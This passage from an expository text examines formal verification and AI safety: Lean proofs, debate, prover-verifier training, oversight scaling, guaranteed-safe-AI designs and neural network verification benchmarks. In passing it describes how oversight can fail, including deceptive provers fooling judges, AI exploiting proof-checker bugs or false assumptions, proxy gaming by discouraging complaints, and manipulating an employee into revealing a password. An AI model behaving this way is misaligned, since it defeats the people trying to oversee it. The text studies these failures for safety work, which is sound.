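Understanding a proof shows which ideas made it work and what else they might prove, which a certificate can't do. Rubinstein's guide to the argument, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still rested on thirteen unproved hypotheses. This gap in understanding doesn't matter to the question of whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. It would matter more for a machine, because its owners need some idea of how it will behave if an assumption behind its proof turns out to be false.

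### The same criteria for an AI system

The four criteria can also be applied to claims about software. The $100 payment limit does well on all of them, whereas "this AI system is safe" fails on two:

| Criterion | Riemann hypothesis | "This program never sends more than $100" | "This AI system is safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement means what people mean | Experts had vetted it beforehand | The owner can read it | No agreed statement exists |
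| Others can rebuild and examine the same object | Dozens of people did | Yes, if the company publishes the code | Possible for fixed weights, if the developer shares them |
| The proof establishes that statement | Yes, from Lean's standard axioms | Yes, if the payment network behaves as assumed | Only for a mathematical description of the world |
| The checker is reliable | Several checkers agree | The same checkers would do | The same checkers would do |

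The first failure concerns the statement to be proved. Mathematicians had agreed on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before Claude existed, and Mathlib's definition was not written to suit this proof. Safety has no such agreed definition, so somebody would have to write one, perhaps the developer whose system it would be used to judge.

It would probably also be long, which causes trouble even in mathematics. A recent Lean proof establishes the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. According to Xena, its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the catalogue's exceptional groups.

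The other failure is in the link between the proof and the world. All the numbers and functions in the Riemann proof are defined in Lean from a few axioms, so nothing that happens outside Lean can make the theorem false. An AI system acts on people, computers and markets, which Mathlib doesn't define. A proof of safety would be about a mathematical description of these things, and a proof checker can't check whether that description is accurate.

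The Riemann certificate covers one of Claude's outputs. It isn't evidence about Claude itself, because a dangerous system could also produce a correct proof. Even a file that contains a correct proof might do damage. Buzzard compiles AI-generated code in an isolated environment because, in theory, it could delete his files. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran their final checks on an inert export of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original could not interfere.

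People could still make good use of an unverified AI by accepting only answers that come with certificates of correctness they can check, in a form that can't have any other effect. This would work for mathematics and some software, but not for most business plans or medical advice, because nobody can write down in advance everything that makes such an answer good.

### AI systems that check other AI systems

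When no certificate is available, a person has to judge the answer, and AI systems can help. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks a winner. Each system gains by exposing flaws in the other's case.

Suppose one AI claims that a payment program of 10,000 lines keeps to the $100 limit. Its opponent replies that line 7,214 sends money without comparing the amount with $100. If the first AI disputes this, the judge can read only that line. Irving and colleagues showed that if both sides play perfectly, a judge with little computing power can settle the same class of problems as the verifier in an interactive proof.

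Real debaters don't play perfectly. A false argument may have 1,000 steps, and if neither AI can find the faulty one, the honest side can't show the judge where the argument fails. The judge may also reward the more persuasive debater. The example works well because a line of code either contains the comparison or doesn't, but a dispute about whether an investment is prudent may never be settled by a single such fact.

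*Prover-verifier training* uses a similar contest to make a model's answers easier to check. Developers train a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. They then train a more capable model, the prover, in two roles. They reward it for getting the verifier to accept correct solutions in one role and wrong solutions in the other. They repeat the process, so the verifier is trained on increasingly convincing wrong solutions.

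OpenAI researchers tried this on school mathematics problems in 2024. People working under time pressure became better at judging the honest prover's solutions but worse at judging the deceptive one's. The training therefore helps most when the developer already knows the prover is honest.

It is unclear how well either method will work as the systems it supervises become more capable. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) treats oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger opponent and gives both players Elo scores, as in chess. A chess player who is 400 points behind can expect to score about one point in eleven games. In the paper's model, skill at overseeing is flat while a system is too weak to do the task at all, then rises with general ability, and levels off once more ability no longer helps.

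Engels applied the model to four games, and also to chains of oversight, in which a trusted system checks a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of the next. When the gap in general ability was 400 points, the estimated success rates were:

| Game | Success rate of the chain |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, in which code may contain a hidden weakness | 10.0% |
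| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fell further when the strongest system was even more capable. These are calculations from models playing games in 2025, so we can't use them to predict how often people would succeed in overseeing a superintelligence. But they are evidence against the idea that a chain of overseers will work simply because each step is small. A method that fails about half the time in its best game may help catch mistakes, but it can't verify that there are none.

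### Does a chain of supervisors ever end?

Gumbau Mezquita argues that no chain of this kind could provide an unconditional certificate. He claims that any supervisor able to audit an AGI must itself be an AGI, so it needs its own supervisor, which needs another, and the same undecidability recurs at every level.

The premise is doubtful, because "audit" can mean two things. If it means deciding whether any given AGI is safe, Rice's theorem implies that no supervisor can do it, however capable, so adding more levels of supervision doesn't help. But if the supervisor only has to check a certificate that the AGI supplies, it can be far simpler than the AGI. Lean's kernel, for example, has no general intelligence, yet it checked a proof that the world's best number theorists could not explain.

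The kernel could still contain errors, so it too may seem to need checking. Lean's developers have partly addressed this by proving that a checker works. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that strong AI models caused a brief spike in bugs found in Lean's checkers during 2026. Some people also worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an AI do this unless asked, but he wanted a checker that nobody could fool this way.

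The result was con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under his supervision. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the proof shows everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory, so con-leche can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. This rules out programming mistakes in the checker's code. The compiler that turns this code into a running program could still have a bug, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking method. A bug would now have to affect both languages' compilers, or the software that supports them, in the same way.

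Claude wrote con-leche, the checker that people then used on Claude's own proof, but nobody has to take Claude's word for the proof about con-leche, because Lean's official kernel checked it. They do have to trust that kernel and the consistency of set theory. Because of Gödel's second theorem, every such chain of checks ends in an assumption, so Gumbau Mezquita is right that the certificate is conditional. But the conditions are few and people can state them, and a cleverer supervisor would not remove them.

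His argument is stronger when the supervisor has to use judgement, as in a debate about an investment. The judge's ability then limits what the chain can establish, and a more capable debater may find more ways to mislead. Such a debater could also look for bugs in a proof checker. But developers can fix a bug for every later proof, and con-leche shows that they can rule out a whole class of bugs in advance, while nobody knows how to do the same for a human judge.

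## Stating what should be proved

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers about 372 open problems in mathematics. Within a day it withdrew three of them for errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of those three had a Lean proof. Many of the others did, but Lean had not always checked what the paper claimed. Of the 290 results with Lean code, about 38 (13%) had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem.

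The figure comes from Kevin Buzzard's November post on Xena, which doesn't explain how he counted. Buzzard adds that OpenAI never claimed the code stated the main theorems, but Novaknown repeated the number without this caveat. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Lean made no mistake, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily believe that Lean had checked the conjecture.

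A machine-checked proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can "blow up". They found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. If the Lean statement is right, the Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it is not evidence that the written argument is correct. They also show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. So no program can be relied on to translate every text faithfully, and somebody has to read the formal statement.

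### Mistakes that a proof exposes and mistakes that it hides

Buzzard gives a small example of a misstatement. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's Lean version uses "natural numbers" instead, which in Lean include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a statement, but nobody can prove it, so anyone who tries will probably discover the mistake.

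A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because the proof still succeeds, as it did when the owner of the payment program forgot to limit the daily total.

Long definitions make such mistakes harder to spot. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code before any proof begins. Buzzard thinks the successful proof of the classification of finite simple groups is the best evidence that its definitions are right. Mathematicians already believed the theorem, and a wrong definition would probably have made it false. Safety claims lack this check, because nobody knows beforehand whether the system is safe.

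The computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton have objected to formal verification since 1979, when they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing it. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they name specification as one of three faults in automated proof. Their argument seems stronger for statements than for proofs, because a small program can check a proof, but only people can judge whether a statement expresses what they want, and their attention is limited.

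### World model, specification and verifier

The most developed plan for applying proof to advanced AI is "guaranteed safe AI". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines it by three components: a specification, a verifier and a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its environment. The verifier produces either a proof that the AI meets the specification or an upper limit on the probability that the AI violates it. The AI can remain a black box if the verifier checks each output.

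Some specifications don't need a world model. "Never send an instruction to pay more than $100" concerns only the program's output. But "Never cause the company to miss a bill" depends on what happens afterwards, so a proof needs a description of customers, banks and everything else that affects the company's cash.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide:

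| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, so the assumptions stay implicit in the training data | Models of cause and effect that experts have audited | None needed, because the property holds in every possible world |
| Specification | None | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Everything that people might want, in every context |
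| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | Automated search for inputs that cause failures | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

The $100 limit on instructions reaches the top level for the world model and the verifier, but only the intermediate level for the specification. A higher-level specification usually makes the world model and the verifier harder to provide.

People are especially hard to include in a world model, since an accurate and complete model of human behaviour would itself be an AGI. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people loosely, as engineers do with other uncertain environments, so that the proof must hold for a range of behaviour. For a chatbot that gives advice, the range would have to include people who misuse good advice, and a chatbot that was safe with everyone in that range might have to say almost nothing.

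The world model can also be wrong. Suppose a developer proves that a system stays safe in the model, and the model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in any given second. Dalrymple and colleagues give the resulting guarantee for n steps as (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the chance of error per step. The guaranteed probability that the system is still safe is about 92% after a day and practically zero after a year. The system may well stay safe for much longer, but the proof no longer gives any reason to think so.

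Specification writers often use a *proxy*, something measurable that usually correlates with what they care about. A chatbot's developer might count complaints instead of measuring harm. A capable system looking for ways to reduce complaints could then do so without reducing harm, for instance by discouraging people from complaining. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate for a system with strong planning abilities to satisfy it safely.

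### The argument that only proof will do

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go further and argue that proof is the only way to guarantee control of AGI. They want powerful hardware to run only proof-carrying code, and dangerous devices to check a *provable contract*, a formal rule built into secure hardware, before acting. For example, a drone might take off only if given a proof that its flight meets the rule.

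They expect neural networks to discover useful methods, which AI would then rewrite as ordinary code with a proof. The deployed systems would run that code, because they consider neural networks too messy to verify. They admit that a system may not be able to explain its own knowledge in code until it is about as intelligent as an AGI, which could be too late. Alternatively, they suggest that a second AI could extract the knowledge by studying the first one's weights.

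Tegmark and Omohundro base part of their case on Gödel's completeness theorem, which is different from his incompleteness theorems. It states that if a sentence is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies some axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. From this and the fact that computers have finitely many states, they conclude that any safety property that has no proof can be violated, and that a powerful AI may find a way to do so.

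This is correct for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely, although the only proof may be an exhaustive check too long for anyone to carry out. It doesn't follow for a system in the outside world, because the lack of a proof shows only that the property fails in some world that fits the axioms, which may not be ours. For example, if the axioms leave open whether the payment network repeats instructions, no proof can show that a request for $100 moves at most $100, even if the real network never repeats them.

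Their other argument is better. A clever AI can manipulate what people believe and fabricate evidence, but it can't make a correct checker accept a false theorem. As they put it, an AI can't do what is provably impossible. But this holds only if the proof's assumptions are true, so an intelligent adversary would look for a false one. In a real example they mention, researchers hid a capacitor in a chip. Running a rare instruction repeatedly charged the capacitor until it opened a back door. A proof about the chip's intended design would not have covered the capacitor.

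### A DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens

Dalrymple and colleagues list "DNA synthesizers that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" among the tasks that don't require a complex specification. A DNA synthesiser builds DNA molecules to order. Each order is written in the letters A, C, G and T, so the specification can resemble the $100 limit. It could require the machine's controller to refuse any order that contains a sequence on a list of dangerous ones.

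Suppose every listed sequence is 50 letters long. An order of 1,000 letters contains 951 stretches of that length. The controller compares each stretch with the list and refuses the order if any of them matches. The proof has two cases, a match or no match, and covers every possible order. It involves no biology, because biologists already did that work when they wrote the list.

The rule covers less than it seems to, because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. Most amino acids have several codons, the three-letter DNA sequences that encode them. The controller could translate each order and compare the proteins, but then the specification must also include the table that matches codons to amino acids. A rule about single orders also doesn't cover what someone might assemble from several.

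Each broader claim requires a description of more of the world, and leaves more to assumption:

| Claim | What the proof has to describe | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The controller refuses every order that contains a listed sequence | The orders, the list and the controller's code | The chip runs the code correctly |
| It also refuses other spellings of the listed proteins | The table of spellings | The organism that receives the DNA uses this table |
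| The machine never makes a listed sequence | Valves, chemicals and possible kinds of tampering | The parts behave as engineers measured, and no other kind of tampering works |
| Nobody uses the machine to help assemble a listed pathogen | Other orders, other machines and the customers' actions | Customers and other suppliers behave as the model allows |
| The machine never makes DNA that harms anyone | The effects of any DNA on any living thing, and a definition of harm | Almost everything in the description |

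In all five rows, people also have to trust that the list or definition is right. The first claim requires little else. The third already depends on measurements, which proof cannot replace. Nobody knows how to write the description required for the last claim.

A stricter machine would make only sequences that a biosafety board had approved. It would refuse even pathogens nobody had thought of, unless the board approved one by mistake. In the terms used for verifiers, the machine would be sound but far from complete, because researchers constantly order new sequences and it would refuse even the harmless ones until the board approved them.

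Tegmark and Omohundro write that DNA machines "would not operate without a proof of safety", and that AI systems for biochemical design would produce only designs provably safe for humans. The second requirement belongs in the last row, though the first can be read as requiring only an approved list.

### Five objections from engineering

Engineers who doubt these plans often begin by noting that a proof is about symbols, not the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to find errors in its software, but this was no evidence that the parachute would open. Defenders reply that every branch of engineering works with simplified descriptions. Chip designers, for instance, follow layout rules, and the resulting chips are extremely reliable.

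*On Controllability of AI* quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who adds that a proof based on current physics may become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that existing theories are accurate within known limits, and that a specification can require the system to stay within them. This is a good answer about physics, but the first objection doesn't depend on new physics. Engineers know how reliable parachutes and chips are because they have tested them, so a guarantee about either includes a measured failure rate as well as a proof.

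The next objection is that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Predicting how a new virus would affect people might require simulating a human body, with its roughly 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022 researchers in Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, exceptionally simple cell. Defenders point out that a synthesiser which checks a list needs no such simulation. Both sides are right, because predicting a virus's effects and checking a list are in different rows of the table.

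Dalrymple and colleagues also argue more generally that if AI becomes dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible, because such an AI must be able to predict the world well. That doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, whereas a verifier needs a model that is right about every plan the attacker might choose. Their more convincing argument is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write a model, but not to expect a strong guarantee.

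Even a perfect model of biology would need data about the initial state of the body it models. Whether a molecule is poisonous depends on what human cells contain, which nobody can deduce from the laws of physics. The data are hard to collect. In 2024 scientists at Google and Harvard published a 1.4-petabyte map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote and propose inferring the missing facts from observations, allowing cautiously for error. A verifier could then work with a range of possible bodies instead of an exact one. But the wider the range, the more likely it is to include a body that the molecule would harm, in which case the verifier could not prove the molecule safe.

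A fourth objection is that AI may not be able to help in time. It may be good at finding proofs but no better than human experts at modelling cells or societies, and AI that could model them better might already be too dangerous. AI systems now write proofs that no mathematician can explain, so the shortage of proofs that worried people in 2023 has largely gone. But a better theorem prover doesn't supply the facts about a cell that a model needs. For specifications, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could criticise drafts and find cases where two drafts give different results. Given "$100 per payment" and "$100 a day", such a tool might ask the owner whether she would allow two payments of $60 on the same afternoon. Her answer would have revealed the mistake in the original specification, but only if somebody, or the tool, had thought of the second draft.

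The last objection is that a proof about a machine doesn't show that the machine in use is the one the proof describes. Someone might have replaced a chip, and the user of an online chatbot can't inspect the hardware at all. Tegmark and Omohundro want devices to erase their cryptographic keys when they detect tampering, so that an altered machine can't pass as the original. They say that proving a device would detect every physically possible attack is still an open challenge, and warn that an attacker could disable machines by triggering these defences deliberately. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme that she directs, Ammann also treats the link between a proof and the actual system as an open problem. She expects that cryptography and supply-chain controls can help, after further work.

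### How the research programmes have changed

Ammann's programme is part of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the British government. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a *gatekeeper*, a verified check between the AI and the world.

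By 2026, AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, so the programme moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building tools for formal modelling and proof. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, where the systems are mostly software and the world model can be comparatively small.

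The new plan is more modest about who will use the guarantees. Its verified software would protect whatever runs it, while the gatekeeper in the earlier plan would have restrained all powerful AI systems. Ammann still hopes to extend the methods to energy networks, medical devices and other physical systems. For scientific models, such as those of epidemics or the climate, she suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness.

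She also expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI produces more of the proofs. Part of the programme therefore develops tools that help people write and audit them, for instance by revealing edge cases and hidden assumptions. Another tool would compare a running system's observations with its world model and report any mismatch. A proof made in advance can rest on an assumption that later fails, and this tool would at least alert people to the failure, though perhaps only after the damage. The programme also studies how the people affected should decide which risks are acceptable, since no theorem can determine that.

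The founders of the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) are Shafi Goldwasser, one of the inventors of interactive proofs; the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan; and Adam Tauman Kalai, who previously worked on safety at OpenAI. They want to define safety properties before building the mechanisms that provide them, find out which properties are impossible, and learn when guarantees still hold after several systems are combined.

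They take cryptography as their model. Designers once made ciphers by trial and error, and others broke them. Progress came when researchers found precise definitions of security. Under one of these, an encryption method is secure if an attacker who chooses two messages and sees one of them encrypted can only guess which it was. The definition rules out learning anything useful from the encrypted text, so it doesn't need to list the harms a leak could cause.

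A similar definition for AI would avoid much of the difficulty with "harm", but it is far from clear that one exists. An encrypted message is supposed to be useless to an attacker, whereas people want an AI's answers because they can use them. Attackers have also broken well-defined ciphers by measuring how long a computer took to run them, which the definitions had left out. RESI's interest in impossibility results is therefore sensible, because they could show early on which definitions to abandon.

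### A target that moves

Großmann doubts that better definitions can solve the problem for alignment as a whole. People disagree about values, as described earlier, and he argues that what counts as acceptable also depends on facts that nobody knows yet. Suppose an AI helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind, which appears harmless. If a new pathogen that relies on a similar interaction later emerges, the same help becomes dangerous, and no specification written beforehand could have mentioned that pathogen.

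Großmann also rejects judging the AI by the eventual outcome. If an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2000, its makers would have thought it was doing what they intended. If transformers later caused great harm, the AI would count as misaligned all along under a test based on outcomes. A property that depends on an unlimited future can't be verified before deployment. Fixing the specification in advance makes verification possible but leaves out whatever people learn afterwards.

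The AI may also change the standard it is judged by. If people who work with AI agents every day become comfortable giving them more freedom, a later system may satisfy a specification that the public would once have rejected. Großmann calls this *performative target shift*. Keeping the old specification would prevent the AI from influencing it, but would also prevent people from updating it when they change their minds for good reasons.

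Some philosophers propose aligning AI with principles that people choose through a fair process, so that nobody has to find the one correct set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible, but replies that somebody then has to define a fair process. Tegmark and Omohundro's design includes rules for changing rules, such as a voting procedure for updating a contract. A proof could show that a machine counts the votes correctly and applies the result. That would leave the kind of question Großmann raises, such as whether the right people have a vote.

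His argument is much weaker against narrow properties, and he accepts that developers can achieve well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. Tegmark and Omohundro similarly say that provable safety is worth working on before anyone can formalise "don't harm humans", because proving easily stated properties, especially in cybersecurity, would already prevent a good deal of harm. One property they give as an example is that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials.

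The remaining disagreement is about how much protection such properties provide. If an AI persuaded an employee to reveal a password, it could log in without violating the specification, because the password would be valid. A correct proof would still rule out any break-in through a flaw in the verified software, as long as the hardware worked as described. That would be a considerable gain now that AI systems find such flaws in large numbers, and it wouldn't require agreement on human values.

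## Proving properties of neural networks

When researchers verify a neural network, they usually prove that for every input in a given region, the output stays in a given set. For example, they might prove that a network that decides payments never outputs a payment above $100 for any request up to $10,000.

The property researchers study most is *local robustness*. An image classifier is locally robust around a photograph it labels correctly if it gives the same label to every image whose colour values each differ from the photograph's by at most a small amount, ε.

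Even a tiny region holds too many images to test. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. If each value can stay the same or move one step up or down, the region contains more than 10^1465 images.

### Why the check is hard

Properties of a network that data passes through once are hard to prove because there are so many cases to check. The cases come from *ReLU*, the rule that replaces a negative total with zero and keeps a positive one, so ReLU(−2) is 0 and ReLU(3) is 3. Undecidability is not the obstacle, because the network does a fixed amount of arithmetic.

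In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a property is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. Their proof turns logical formulas into networks, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) recount in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*.

For example, let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and take the condition "A or B or not C". The total A + B + (1 − C) is 0 if the condition is false and at least 1 if it is true, so ReLU(1 − total) is 1 if the condition is false and 0 if it is true. Adding these results over all the conditions in a formula gives the number of false ones.

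The network must also exclude inputs such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false. For each input x between 0 and 1, it computes x − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.5), which is 0 at both ends and positive in between. An input for which all these results are zero is a setting that makes the whole formula true. A method that quickly found such an input, or ruled one out, for every network would therefore quickly solve every formula of this kind. Proving that no violation exists is coNP-complete, like the verification problem that Yao studied.

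Proving properties of transformers can be even harder. In a transformer, an operation called *attention* lets each position in a text gather information from other positions. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study a simplified version in which each position takes information only from the position with the highest score, instead of a mixture. Their transformers accept or reject each text, and they study the problem of deciding whether a given transformer accepts at least one text.

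They prove that this question is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with exponential memory. Under standard assumptions, the worst-case time grows doubly exponentially, roughly like 2^(2^n).

This is because a small transformer can be built to accept only very long texts. It can check that a text consists of numbered blocks, such as 0000a#0001b#0010a# and so on up to 1111, that the numbers rise by one, and that neighbouring letters follow given rules. With longer numbers, the blocks can represent a computer's memory, and the text can record an entire run of that computer step by step. The shortest text that the transformer accepts may then be doubly exponential in length. For n = 10, 2^(2^n) has 309 digits.

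Real language models have a maximum input length, which excludes such texts, so the theorem doesn't show that a chatbot is this hard to verify. A length limit doesn't make verification easy, though. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) has about 10^90 possible inputs of only 20 tokens.

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin prove the same complexity for deciding whether two of the transformers they study accept exactly the same texts. A developer might want to check for such a match after an update.

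### Following bounds through a network

Verifiers avoid trying every input by calculating with ranges. Consider a tiny network that computes

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

for x from −1 to 1, with the property that y is never negative. The property is true. The output is 0 until x reaches 0, rises to 0.5 as x does, and then stays at 0.5.

*Interval bound propagation* tries to prove this as follows:

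1. Since x lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1.
2. Since x − 0.5 lies between −1.5 and 0.5, ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5.
3. So y is at least 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and at most 1 − 0 = 1.

These bounds are correct, because every possible y lies between them. But they allow negative values, so they neither prove the property nor show a violation. The calculation treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on the same x. It combines ReLU(x) = 0, which requires x to be 0 or less, with ReLU(x − 0.5) = 0.5, which requires x to be 1.

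The error tends to grow as it passes through more layers. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used plain intervals for some intermediate steps of a more precise method. This moved the lower bound on an output by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer network.

*Linear relaxation* keeps track of x by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. If a unit's total z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

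λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where λ can be any number from 0 to 1. In the example, the upper line for ReLU(x − 0.5) is 0.25(x + 1), and the lower line for ReLU(x) is λx. So y is at least λx − 0.25(x + 1).

With λ = 0, the worst case is −0.5, as before. With λ = 0.25, the terms in x cancel and y is at least −0.25 everywhere. That halves the error, but no choice of λ raises the bound to zero.

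### Splitting the problem into cases

The proof succeeds if we split the region at x = 0.5. When x is between −1 and 0.5, ReLU(x − 0.5) is always 0, so y equals ReLU(x) and can't be negative. When x is between 0.5 and 1, ReLU(x) is at least 0.5 and ReLU(x − 0.5) is at most 0.5, so plain intervals show that y is at least 0. The two cases cover every input, as in the proof about the payment program.

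*Branch and bound* automates this. The verifier calculates bounds for a region and sets the region aside if they prove the property. If it finds an input that violates the property, it reports that input and stops. Otherwise, it splits the region and repeats the process on each part.

Verifiers often split on a unit instead of an input, handling separately the cases where the unit's total is positive and where it is negative. In each case the ReLU is a single straight line, so it adds no approximation error. Only units whose sign is uncertain across the region need splitting. Splitting k such units produces up to 2^k cases, which is 1,024 for 10 units and about 10^15 for 50.

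In practice most cases never arise. The tiny network has two uncertain units, which give four combinations of signs, but x can't be both below 0 and above 0.5, which rules out one. A single split was then enough. Better bounds let the verifier discard large groups of cases at once, and much of the field's progress has come from improving these bounds. A larger region usually makes more units uncertain, which increases the number of possible cases.

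### A vote among noisy copies

Bound propagation requires access to a network's weights and works less well as networks grow. *Randomised smoothing*, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed in 2019, needs only the network's outputs. It builds a new classifier that adds random noise to many copies of an input, has the original network label each copy, and returns the most common label.

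Suppose the noise in each input value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, A, and pB the probability that it gets the next most common one. The smoothed classifier then returns A for every input closer than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two points are 2.326 and −2.326, and R is about 1.16.

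The formula describes the worst-case network. Moving the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. Label A loses the most copies when the inputs that get label A all lie on one side of a flat boundary and the cloud moves straight towards it. For 99% of the cloud to be on the A side, its centre must be 2.326 standard deviations from the boundary, a distance of 1.16. After a move of that length, only half the copies get label A, and after a longer move, A can lose the vote.

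R measures the combined change to all the input values. For an image with 150,528 colour values between 0 and 1, a distance of 1.16 allows any change to a single value. But if every value changes by the same amount, each can change by only about 0.003, which is less than one step on a 255-step colour scale.

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so developers estimate it from a sample, which makes the guarantee probabilistic. If 688 noisy copies all get label A, developers can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.99, because a network with a lower pA would produce that result less than once in 1,000 attempts. The radius grows slowly as samples are added. If 100,000 copies all agreed, it would rise to about 1.9 at the same level of confidence.

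The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier. The original network inside it may mislabel a photograph that the smoothed classifier labels correctly. A company that checked the smoothed version and then ran the original, to save hundreds of calculations per answer, would have no guarantee.

### The annual competition

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. The 2025 round had eight teams, 16 regular sets of problems and 9 additional ones, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. By 2026 there were eleven teams and 24 regular sets. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give these results for three of the tools on the 3,373 regular problems:

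| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (first place) | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck (second place) | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| SuperSimple (ninth place) | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |

The winner, which combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor, solved 94% of the problems. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced Vibecheck in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, looks for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxation without splitting. It did nearly as well as the others at finding violations but proved far fewer properties. It ran without a graphics processor, which may explain part of the difference.

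Participants voted on which problem sets to include, and some proposers had removed problems that were too easy, so the 94% is not an estimate of the share of useful properties that can be proved.

Some reported proofs may also be wrong. The organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the tool in fourth place and one from the winner. They usually don't know the right answer, so they notice a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Some sets of problems are designed to catch errors. One contains 100 networks built from logical formulas, much as in Katz's proof, and half of the formulas are known to have a solution. Another contains counterexamples that are deliberately hard to find.

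Tools don't yet have to supply a certificate with each proof, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Until they do, anyone relying on a result has to trust a large, complicated program, whereas a Lean proof mainly requires trusting a small one. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so a network that satisfies a property only narrowly in exact arithmetic may violate it when it runs.

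VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers), was the largest network in the competition. Only 18 of the problems used it, and they covered changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image.

However, the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. One set includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the input region into small squares. The competition's set of vision transformers has two networks with at most 76,000 parameters, but each takes 3,072 inputs. Their designers made them unusually shallow and replaced one standard component to make verification easier. They label only about 60% of images correctly.

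Developers can also train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove, but this makes it less accurate. One design in the competition sorts small photographs into ten categories. When its developer trained it for changes of up to 2 steps in 255, it labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly, and a verifier could prove robustness for 66.0% of them. For changes of up to 8 steps, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

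### Aircraft and drones

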